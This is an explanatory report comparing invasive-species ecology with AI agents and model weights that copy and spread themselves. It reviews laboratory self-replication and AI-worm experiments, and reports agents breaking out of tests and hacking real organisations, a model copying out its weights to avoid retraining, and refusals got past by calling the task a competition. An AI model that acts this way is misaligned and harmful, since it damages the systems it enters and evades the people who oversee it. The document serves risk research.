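# Invasive species control as a precedent for limiting the spread of AI agents and model weights

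## What is being compared, and who has compared them?

An invasive species is a plant, animal or microbe that people have moved outside its native range, where it spreads and does harm. Some biologists leave harm out of the definition. Vilà, Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Viewing Emerging Human Infectious Epidemics through the Lens of Invasion Biology*, require only that people introduced the species, that its populations sustain themselves and that it spreads rapidly. Invasive species control means keeping such species out, and finding and removing the ones that get in. Governments do this with shipping rules, border inspections, surveys of lakes and forests, traps and poison.

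In 2026 several writers began to compare invasive species with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people can copy, or that can copy themselves, onto computers outside the developer's control. Both model weights and AI agents can spread this way. A model's weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using software tools.

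### One mussel, four stages

Biologists usually divide an invasion into four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. The zebra mussel, a fingernail-sized freshwater species, went through all four in North America within a few years.

The first stage was transport. The mussel is native to lakes in southern Russia and south-eastern Europe, and its microscopic larvae drift in open water for some weeks before they settle on a hard surface. Cargo ships carrying little freight pump water into their tanks as ballast to stay stable, and a ship that filled its tanks in a European river port could take on larvae. To stop the mussel at this stage, a government has to regulate ships, for example by requiring crews to replace the harbour water with seawater in mid-ocean or treat it on board.

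Introduction occurs when the organism enters its new environment alive. Ships loading cargo in the Great Lakes pumped out their ballast water, and in 1988 biologists found zebra mussels in Lake St. Clair, near Detroit, where they had probably been living for a year or two. Many introductions fail because the arrivals die or never find a mate. Port inspectors and survey teams look for newcomers at this stage, while there are still few of them.

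Establishment is the point at which a population sustains itself without new arrivals. A female zebra mussel can release up to a million eggs a year, and males shed sperm into the same water, so once enough adults lived close together in Lake St. Clair, they could sustain the population without ships bringing more. Even a perfect ballast rule would not have removed the mussels already there by then. Managers can still search for colonies and destroy them before they spread, which they call early detection and rapid response. Removing every individual from a defined area is called eradication.

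The mussels then spread, and by 1990 they were in all five Great Lakes. Larvae drifted through the canal at Chicago into the Illinois River and on towards the Mississippi. Barges carried adults on their hulls, and people towed them overland on pleasure boats to waters that no cargo ship could reach, as far away as Texas. The mussels clog the intake pipes of power stations and waterworks, and they threaten native mussels such as the endangered Higgins' eye. Agencies facing a population this large mostly settle for containment, which means keeping it within limits without removing it. They inspect and wash boats on the road between lakes, while utilities pay to keep their pipes clear.

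Vilà and colleagues put the measures in much the same order, and say that managing the routes of arrival is a prerequisite for effective surveillance, early response and mitigation. They also separate primary introduction (how a species first reaches a region) from secondary spread (how it moves around once it is there). Ocean-going ships brought the zebra mussel across the Atlantic, but trailered boats caused much of its spread inland, so a rule that applies only to ships does not affect recreational boaters.

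### Vectors and pathways

Managers use two words for the means of arrival. A vector is the thing that carries an organism to a new place, such as ballast water, a boat hull or a wooden crate. A pathway is the route or activity by which arrivals happen, such as shipping or the pet trade. (In medicine "vector" usually means an animal that carries a disease, such as a mosquito, and some invasion biologists use it that way too.)

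Vectors and pathways need different remedies. An inspector can drain, heat or scrape a vector. A pathway is something people do for a living or for pleasure, and governments seldom want to end it, so they have to decide which parts to regulate and who pays. One pathway also tends to contain several vectors. In shipping, for example, cleaning the ballast tanks does not remove the mussels on the hull.

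The Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, sorts the pathways by which species reach new places into six classes, with 44 subcategories. People may release a species on purpose, or it may escape from captivity. It may arrive as a contaminant in goods or as a stowaway on a vehicle, which includes travel in a ship's ballast water or on its hull. It may move along a corridor such as a canal, or spread unaided from a place where people had already introduced it. A single species can fall into several classes. Vilà and colleagues list the Chinese mitten crab as both an escapee from fish farms and aquariums and a stowaway on ships. The zebra mussel crossed much of Europe by canal and the Atlantic by ship. In 2021 it also turned up in American pet shops, alive inside balls of aquarium moss, which US ballast water rules, by then about three decades old, did not cover.

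The terms "pathway" and "vector" also apply fairly well to AI. Theft and publication of weights are both pathways, while portable drives and hacked employee accounts are vectors. A company that bans portable drives removes one vector of theft, but the weights can still be stolen through others.

### Three AI cases

The comparison gets harder on the AI side, where at least three things could correspond to the mussel. They differ in what reproduces and in what the copies need afterwards.

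**Weight files that people copy.** In this case the file is inert and a person does all the copying. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, puts the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at roughly one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A copy can sit on a disk for years without electricity or a network connection, but running it takes powerful chips, a lot of electricity and somebody who wants to use it. Some copies are stolen, but many developers also publish open-weight models that anyone can lawfully download.

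Stored model weights may not form a population at all. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) apply the mathematics of population ecology to AI and count only active systems. Copying weights adds to the population only if it results in another running system that can help to add more. By that rule, a thousand stolen copies on disconnected drives make a population of zero, which is formally correct but doesn't mean the copies pose little risk.

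**Agents that copy their own weights.** In this case the software does the copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the supporting software the code needs to run). Each copy then needs a continuing supply of chips and electricity, which it must pay for or steal. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, regards this need as the only limit on such copying that comes from the technology itself, and thinks people will mostly have to build any other limits.

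Of the three cases, this one looks most like the mussel, because the copies have something like birth and death rates. Crawley and Tanaka list the ways a population of agents loses members: an agent uses up its computing budget, loses access to its machine, or gets caught and shut down. One successful copy doesn't show that the population will grow, because growth requires additions to outpace losses. If the population does grow, it could become very hard to stop. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that once an agent has left the infrastructure it started on and begun to replicate, "there is no single off switch". The paper also separates people who deliberately launch self-replicating agents from agents that start copying on their own initiative, which is close to the treaty's distinction between release and escape. Deliberate release is plausible, since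 Ball reports having met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to do it.

**Agents that run on hosted models.** Some agents don't include model weights. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, lets a user set up an agent whose character, instructions and memory are stored in a handful of text files. The program sends requests over the internet to a company's language model. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, the files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and only those files have to move for the agent to spread.

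In the essay's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud hosting service. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to rent a server, downloads the free OpenClaw program onto it, copies its own text files across and starts the program. Two agents with the same personality are then running. On a slow home connection, uploading the text files takes about a second, even if they include a megabyte of accumulated notes, while uploading the terabyte of weights would take more than nine days.

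An agent that copies itself without copying model weights still needs a server, though the essay notes that a free one may do, and a model that will answer its requests. In time it probably needs money too. A hosting company can close the server and a model provider can refuse the requests, but the agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model that no provider controls. The essay compares such agents to computer viruses. It predicts that they will do less harm than models that copy their own weights, but will appear sooner because they take much less skill.

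These three cases can overlap. Crawley and Tanaka describe agents that might break into a computer, download an open-weight model and start it there. In that scenario, people published the weights and an agent copied them, and the model may not be the one the agent runs on.

The best-known incident so far fits none of the three. In 2026, during a test at OpenAI, a large group of agents broke out of the testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into the networks of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did not copy their weights, which kept running on OpenAI's computers. As Ball points out, someone could have unplugged those machines as a last resort. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the incident to distinguish breaking in and breaking out, which have happened, from full escape, which had not happened when Sourbut wrote in October.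 Whether anything multiplied depends partly on the definition. Crawley and Tanaka also count recruiting an AI system that is already running as an addition to the population, and they give this incident as their example.

### Who has drawn the comparison, and why

The Hugging Face attack also brought invasive species into the discussion. Billy Perrigo's TIME article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (1 September 2026) took the attack as a sign that an AI escape could be coming, and used invasive species to explain the risks, since most readers have heard of a species that got loose but few can picture a loose AI.

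Ball used a similar image in Hyperdimensional the same month. The "best analogy" Ball could find was the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem, in this case the entire digital world. Ball thinks that nothing could have prevented the arrival of agents that no human controls, and so has little interest in keeping them out. Ball asks how people can fight the dangerous ones and live with the rest, chiefly through a system for identifying agents. Ball also calls the species "new", where Perrigo calls it "invasive". A new species may turn out to be a parasite or a partner, and Ball expects institutions to decide which.

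A third version comes from the press. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reported on *Evolvable AI* (2026), a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The headline puts the phrase in quotation marks, but it does not appear in the article, which draws comparisons with antibiotic-resistant bacteria and pesticide-resistant pests. The paper is about natural selection among AI systems, which is a different worry from invasion, because a species can invade a continent without evolving and a weight file can spread around the world unchanged. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), an answer to a critic who thought the danger less close than they did, the three acknowledge that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

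Crawley and Tanaka borrow more exact tools from ecology, using equations for animal populations to ask when a group of agents would grow or die out. They call the result a toy theory and do not mean it to predict numbers.

Vilà and colleagues compared biological invasions with human epidemics in a way that is a useful model for testing the comparison with AI. They examined routes of arrival, stages and forecasting tools one at a time, and concluded that many tools from each field could be useful in the other. They also identified differences, such as immunity and the way a pathogen depends on particular hosts. Their task was easier than a comparison with AI because invasive species and pathogens are both biological.

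Applying invasive species control to AI requires separating the lessons that depend on biology from those that depend only on the target multiplying and being hard to find. Swapping ballast water in mid-ocean works against zebra mussels largely because salt water kills freshwater larvae, so it offers no lesson for computer security. The difficulty of eradication may offer one, since the last few survivors are the hardest for survey teams to find and can rebuild the whole population. Even this comparison is imperfect, because zebra mussels have separate sexes and one left alone in a lake cannot reproduce, while a single remaining weight file can be copied any number of times.

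## Can AI systems copy and spread themselves today?

AI systems can copy and spread themselves in a laboratory. Since late 2024, several research groups have had AI agents install working copies of a model on other machines, and by mid-2026 some of those copies were making further copies. Nobody has reported an agent doing this outside a test, although agents have broken into the computers of real organisations.

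The experiments all concern agents, because it is already clear that a person can copy a weight file. It is less clear how much agents can do without the experimenters' help, so the conditions of each test matter as much as the success rates.

### Copying to a machine the agent could already use

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported what it called the first complete self-replication, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. The team tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. Parameters are the numbers in the weight file, and models with more of them are usually more capable and harder to run. Llama produced a separate running copy of itself in 50% of trials and Qwen did so in 90%.

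A critic writing in *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* objected that the team had run few trials and set an easy task, since the copy only had to run on a separate file system. But the critic added that if even weak models can copy themselves, researchers can compare models of different ability under the same conditions to learn what self-copying depends on.

A few months later, Fudan researchers tested whether 32 open-weight models could copy themselves, giving each model ten trials (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). They counted a trial as a success if the copy ran independently of the original and answered queries. Eleven of the models produced such a copy. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in one of its ten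 trials, and one with 123 billion succeeded in seven.

The agents had a lot of help. They already had access to the target machine, which had basic software installed. The test ran in software containers on a physical server. The researchers also supplied the program that let each model type commands. They told each model to replicate, but not how. They left out closed models such as OpenAI's because a copied agent would still depend on the company's servers and would stop when the company switched those servers off.

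Pan and colleagues then tried three harder situations. In one, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and nobody had asked it to copy itself. In another, the target machine lacked software, disk space or an open network connection. In the last, the researchers told the agent to avoid being shut down. At least one attempt succeeded in each situation.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had rated their own models as a low risk for self-replication. Their ratings differ from the Fudan team's findings partly because the companies scored separate sub-tasks, while the Fudan team asked models to carry out the entire replication.

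The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also took the sub-task approach. In April 2025 its researchers Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and staying there for long periods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five leading models tested. In 15 of the 20 families, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, a generous measure. The models could rent machines from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication yet, though all were improving fast.

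RepliBench tests its tasks separately, so its scores cannot show whether a model would complete the whole process in one run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from February 2026, counts only a complete copy, including the weights, as self-replication. Some of the most striking results since then don't meet that standard, because the agent installed a different model from the one running it.

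### Breaking in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Palisade Research required agents to break into a server, which the Fudan tests had not. An agent had to get into a server it had no login for, copy a model and its supporting software to it, and start the model there. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests.

Palisade tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest, with 122 billion parameters, refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. In the other 47, it found the target's website 45 times and took full control of the server 30 times. It started copying itself in 15 runs, and nine of those ended with a working copy, which is 19% of the runs it attempted and 7% of all runs. Because some runs fail at each step, a model can score well on separate steps and still score poorly on the whole task.

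Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model less than a quarter of that size, did better. It produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, on a single data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour. Another small model succeeded in 13%, and its predecessor of the same size failed in all 25 runs.

The researchers also ran closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Agents using these models can't access their own weights, so they copied the Qwen weights instead. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies, because it mostly failed at moving the files and getting the model to run. Claude's improvement therefore came mostly from ordinary system administration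 skills, which developers want their models to have.

Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their own rules on autonomous replication. Palisade notes that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release.

An AI system can keep spreading only if its copies can also copy themselves. Palisade tested this by saving the machines that the 122-billion-parameter model had set up and starting new attacks from them. The success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. If each copy got only one attempt, about one chain of copies in a thousand would complete all three steps. A real agent could try again, so this figure is a better measure of the model's reliability than of how far it could spread.

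In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed three such steps in a row, across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start and did not intervene. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when they stopped it. This shows that a complete chain is possible, but one demonstration is not enough to estimate how often a chain would succeed.

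The target servers were easy to break into because each had a simple flaw, lacked the defences that companies normally run, and stored a login that let the agent into the rest of the machine. Each also had a chip powerful enough to run the model and enough disk space to store it. The instructions named the target, so the agent did not have to search the internet for a suitable machine. Palisade thinks finding one is probably the main obstacle to self-replication in the wild.

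A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported a test in which the agent did search, though only within one small network. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms can use only the flaws their makers planned for, so repairing those flaws stops them. The worm in this test used an open-weight model from 2025 to work out how to attack each machine it found.

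The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm had no information about the network in advance. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent in any run had seven generations, and the average was 5.1. Individual agents often failed, but other copies kept trying the difficult machines until one got in.

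Copies on machines without a powerful chip had no model of their own and sent their requests to copies that had one. The average of 20.4 therefore includes agents that would have stopped working if every machine running the model had gone down.

Guan and colleagues gave the worm a starting point inside the network. At first they also gave it computing power from machines outside the network, which they treated as if the worm had already captured them. Every machine in the network had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, and none ran active defences. The researchers call this high share of vulnerable machines artificial. They also built elaborate software around the model to supply technical knowledge it lacked. They think small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information, and could reason well enough once they had it. As some support for this view, the worm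 used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

### Cheap household devices

The machines that ran models in these experiments had expensive chips, which are scarce and which their owners usually watch closely. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether self-replication needs such chips. They looked at smart ovens, unbranded TV boxes and similar devices. They ran several separate tests, which are easy to mistake for one.

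In a hardware test, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a Google model with 26 billion parameters among them, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model worked, but people had divided and installed it, as the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a short paragraph would take several minutes.

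In another test, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had to install and run a different small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types. When agents left notes for later copies, the success rate at this task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference, as the security company Red Code reported in *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026).

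The third test combined the steps. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placed a worm on one of them, with instructions to find the others, copy itself to them and start a model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. The devices required no password. GLM-5.2 installed the small Llama on them, so these trials also did not show an agent copying its own weights.

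Zhou and Freeman therefore base their warning on a forecast. Small open-weight models have been improving quickly, and if they continue at the same rate, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman think small systems that carry their own weights may be possible soon after that.

Such systems would be slow. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing devices would take 28 to 51 hours with the small Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours with the Google one, whereas Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy on data-centre machines. The systems would also be weak. The criminal network Kimwolf once controlled more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but 华尔街见闻 puts their combined output at that of only about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre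 chips. The danger is that the copies would be hard to remove, because they would be on devices in people's homes and could not be turned off from one central point.

### The steps a self-sustaining agent needs

An agent that sustains itself has to get into a machine, bring or fetch a model, find and keep hardware that can run it, and repeat the process. Researchers have demonstrated most of these steps, but seldom in the same experiment.

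Only the first has clearly happened in the wild. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the open internet during security tests and broken into three real organisations, none of which had noticed, as Good Morning America reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026). The company had loosened its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. One model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). This was a form of spread, but the software was an ordinary program that contained no model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face the same month also did not copy their weights elsewhere.

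| Step | In a laboratory | In the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | Shown, on machines with planted flaws | Shown, July 2026, by agents that got out of tests |
| Move or obtain weights | Shown, by copying them across or downloading them | Not shown for agents; people do it routinely |
| Find hardware that can run the model | Shown within one 33-machine network; not shown across the internet | Not shown |
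| Pay for the hardware | Shown only in part: agents rented servers as a separate task | Not shown |
| Hold the hardware without paying | Shown for up to seven days, with nobody trying to remove the agent | Not shown |
| Repeat from the new copy | Shown: three steps with complete copies, up to seven generations with some incomplete ones | Not shown |

Moving the weights has turned out to be easier than it sounds. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out without any hint that it could download the model from Hugging Face instead of sending a very large file from the machine it was on. This works only with published models. An agent running on a closed model would first have to steal its weights or switch to a different model. The agents described in *Personality Self-Replicators* consist of a few text files and use a company's model over the internet, so they don't need to move any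 weights. None of the experiments above tested this kind of agent.

The rows on paying and holding have the least evidence. An agent that rents a server needs money and often has to prove its identity, which the models in RepliBench struggled to do. An agent that steals computing power avoids both problems, but the machine's owner may notice that it is slow or that the electricity bill has risen, and no experiment has included an owner who notices.

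### How far the favourable conditions explain the results

Security specialists have objected to almost every one of these studies. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the widely used operating system Rocky Linux, criticized Anthropic's October tests in a social media post. Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers had started the agents with their own software, explicitly ordered them to spread, and deliberately left the target machines unlocked. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and he thought the results still did not support the headline. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security expert Jamieson O'Reilly had made a similar objection to Palisade's study, whose servers had flaws the researchers added on purpose.

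These objections describe the tests correctly, and the researchers concede most of them in their papers, but later work has answered some of them. The early complaint that agents were given access to the target no longer holds after Palisade's study. The complaint that agents were told which machine to attack does not apply to the worm of Guan and colleagues, which had to find its targets. The evidence is also no longer limited to planted flaws, because the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered in July had not planted any for them.

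Some models that no company can withdraw are now also skilled at breaking into computer systems. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that this open-weight successor to GLM-5.2 can build complete attacks by itself, only five months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but a US government centre that tests AI models also rated GLM-5.3 very highly for its ability to attack computer systems. The weakness of the targets is therefore less reassuring than it was in May, though it is still somewhat reassuring because nobody has shown an agent breaking into a well-defended machine and then setting up a copy of itself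 there.

The objection about size has held up better. One specialist, Watkins, told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would attract attention. Watkins also does not think a model as powerful as Mythos could replicate at all at present, because it needs too much hardware. This seems right for the strongest models. Nolan reports that some may have more than five trillion parameters, which confines them to data centres. The argument is already weaker for small models, since the best open-weight result in Palisade's tests came from one of the smaller models, and few people monitor the traffic on their home networks.

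In nearly every run above, a person told the agent to replicate, so the successes show ability but not a tendency to replicate unasked. Some evidence of such a tendency exists, but it comes from unusual set-ups. Palisade's review of earlier work cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had a cluster of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. It also cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The UK institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

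This objection is a good reason to doubt that today's agents will start spreading by themselves. But a person who wants to release one can instruct it to spread, as the experimenters did. Refusals offer little protection against this. Palisade's researchers could often get around the Qwen models' refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

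No later result resolves the objection about persistence. The experiments give a rough estimate of how fast copies are made under easy conditions, but they barely measured how fast copies are lost, because nobody was patching machines, cutting off accounts or switching off slow devices. They were also short. Palisade stopped its chain after three steps, and each run of the June worm ended after seven days.

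## What decides whether a new arrival dies out or takes hold?

A new arrival takes hold if it and its descendants multiply faster than they die. The replication experiments barely measured losses, but ecologists have studied both rates in plants and animals, and some countries have records that go back centuries. Many introductions in those records failed.

Small groups can die out from bad luck that a large population would survive. If ten beetles crawl out of a crate, a late frost or a single bird may kill them all, or nine of them may be male. Frost and birds rarely kill every beetle in a population of ten thousand. Some species would die out however many arrived, such as tropical fish released into a Finnish lake.

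### The number of arrivals

Propagule pressure is the biologists' term for how many individuals arrive, and how often. (A propagule is anything that can start a new population, such as a seed or a pregnant rat.) A simple formula connects it to risk. Suppose that each arrival has the same chance, p, of founding a lasting population, and that arrivals neither help nor hinder each other. One arrival fails with a chance of 1 − p, and all N of them fail with a chance of (1 − p)^N. The chance P that at least one establishes is therefore

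P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each arrival has an independent 1% chance of taking hold (p = 0.01), the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten arrivals and about 63% with a hundred. With a thousand, establishment is almost certain. A government that cuts arrivals from a hundred to ten therefore lowers the chance of establishment from about 63% to about 10%.

| Arrivals before the cut | Chance that at least one establishes | Arrivals after the cut | Chance that at least one establishes |
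|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 100 | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 1% |

Cutting arrivals from 10,000 to 1,000 barely reduces the risk that a species takes hold, but cutting them from 100 to 10 removes most of it. A country with very heavy traffic may therefore spend a lot on inspection and see little benefit until it has cut arrivals a long way. Treating the cargo so that each arrival is less likely to survive has a similar effect, because dividing a small p (the chance that a single arrival takes hold) by ten lowers the risk about as much as dividing N (the number of arrivals) by ten.

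Arrivals usually keep coming, so the risk of establishment adds up over time. At ten arrivals a year, the chance of establishment is about 10% in the first year but about 63% over ten years. Reducing a steady flow mostly delays establishment.

Real arrivals also affect each other. A hundred mussels released from one ballast tank can breed with each other, but one day of bad conditions can kill them all. If they arrive singly over several years, some are more likely to meet good conditions, but they have no mates. AI agents could break the assumption of independence in another way. In Anthropic's tests of October 2026, later copies did better when earlier ones had left them notes. For agents like that, p would rise from one attempt to the next.

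### What biologists have measured

Real introductions broadly follow the formula. In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) screened about 3,000 papers and found 56 that tested whether propagule pressure affects establishment, with 96 separate results. Larger introductions were associated with greater success in every subset of the data, from field plots to worldwide surveys.

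The most useful figures come from 11 experimental studies in which researchers founded populations of different sizes and later checked which had survived. Each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment (successes divided by failures) by about 11. If groups of ten founders succeed once for every ten failures, groups of a hundred would succeed about 11 times for every ten failures, or slightly more than half the time.

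The chance of establishment rose most steeply between 10 and 100 founders. By 100 it was close to its maximum, which was always below certainty. *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* reports a similar limit in a computer model of plant communities, where raising arrivals to 100 plants a year produced no additional invasions. Cassey and colleagues conclude that governments need to cut releases to single figures to have some confidence that a species will not establish, and that only complete exclusion can guarantee it.

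Some biologists had suspected that the link between how many individuals arrive and whether they take hold came entirely from one set of records, on the birds that settlers' societies released in New Zealand in the nineteenth century. The link was somewhat stronger in those records, but not clearly different from the average. Numbers mattered less for plants than for animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner. AI agents don't need a partner either, so the figures for animals may make small numbers of agents look safer than they are.

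The often-quoted "tens rule" says that about one introduced species in ten establishes itself and about one established species in ten becomes invasive, or about one introduced species in a hundred overall. The rule doesn't account for the number of arrivals. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) reports that the original analysis covered only small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia.

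The tens rule fits vertebrates poorly. In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2005) followed animals that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established and about half of those spread, which is roughly one in four overall instead of the one in a hundred the rule predicts. In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) reviewed six leading ideas in the field and put the tens rule among the three with weaker support.

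Even the rule's supporters allowed an exception for insects and other organisms that people release to control weeds. About 61% of these establish, according to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, partly because people release them in large numbers. The share of species that establish therefore depends on how many individuals people bring, so it cannot be a fixed number. Calculating it also requires knowing about the failures, and *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* objects that in most cases nobody recorded them. There is no good reason to expect one escaped AI system in ten to establish itself, or one in a hundred to do harm.

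### Delays before spread

An established species may still take years to spread. The spongy moth, a forest pest that most older works call the gypsy moth, took about 20 years to move 500 metres from where it first escaped near Boston, and then spread over much of the eastern United States. *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island* compares that case with a beetle that arrived at Port-Couvreux in the Kerguelen Islands in 1913. In 1939 an entomologist found the beetle abundant there but could not find it elsewhere in the archipelago. The paper also cites an average delay of 11.8 years for 35 introduced insects.

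Ordinary exponential growth explains some of these delays. A population that starts with ten individuals and doubles every year has only 320 after five years, which few people would notice, and more than 10,000 after ten. *Population growth lags in introduced species* distinguishes this early stage from a prolonged lag, in which a species persists in low numbers for a long time.

Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024) made the largest count of lags, for plants, in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*. They used dated specimens from plant collections to trace 5,711 cases of a species settling in one of nine regions, and found a lag in 35% of them. The lags averaged about 40 years. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore maple in the United Kingdom, first recorded there in 1613.

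Lags are therefore less common than biologists used to think, and Robeck and colleagues attribute the earlier view to unsuitable statistics. Some earlier estimates also relied on thin records. One put the average delay for trees in Europe at 170 years by comparing the date a tree first appeared on planting lists with the date a botanist first recorded it growing wild. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* describes that estimate, but used experimental plantings in Hawaii instead and found short lags.

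Nobody can yet predict which species will lag before spreading. Of the 1,292 plant species that had settled in more than one of the nine regions, 58% showed a lag in some regions but not in others, so location seems to matter more than species. Species that lagged had nearly always reached a different climate by the time they spread. This fits the idea that they needed better conditions to spread, although uneven collecting of specimens could produce the same pattern.

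If a few AI agents escaped and did not spread for a year, that would be weak evidence that they would not spread later, because the conditions that hold them back now, such as hardware prices and the limited skill of small open-weight models, change within months.

### Populations too small to grow

One possible cause of a lag is the Allee effect, in which a species' growth rate rises with its numbers. When the effect is strong, a population below a certain threshold shrinks until it dies out. The effect is named after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932, he and a colleague, Bowen, found that goldfish in water containing silver, which is poisonous to them, lived longer in a group than alone.

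The spongy moth has a strong Allee effect because of the way it mates. Females of the European type can't fly. They give off a scent, called a pheromone, that males have to follow to find them within the few days adults live. Where moths are scarce, many females die unmated.

Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, looked for the threshold in the field. US agencies set more than 100,000 scented traps a year along the edge of the moth's range, from Wisconsin to North Carolina. The researchers drew a boundary around each cluster of neighbouring traps that had caught moths, and checked whether any trap inside it caught a moth the following year. They repeated this for 12 pairs of years, with an average of 1,235 clusters per pair. In all 12 pairs, clusters that covered a larger area were more likely to survive, and in 10 of them,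 denser clusters were also more likely to survive.

Area matters because moths at the edge of a patch wander off to places where they find no mates. A small patch is nearly all edge, while a large one has a dense middle where moths breed fast enough to make up for the losses. In most places where traps caught moths, a patch needed between 1 and 100 square kilometres to have an even chance of lasting another year, so managers can't rely on a single safe size.

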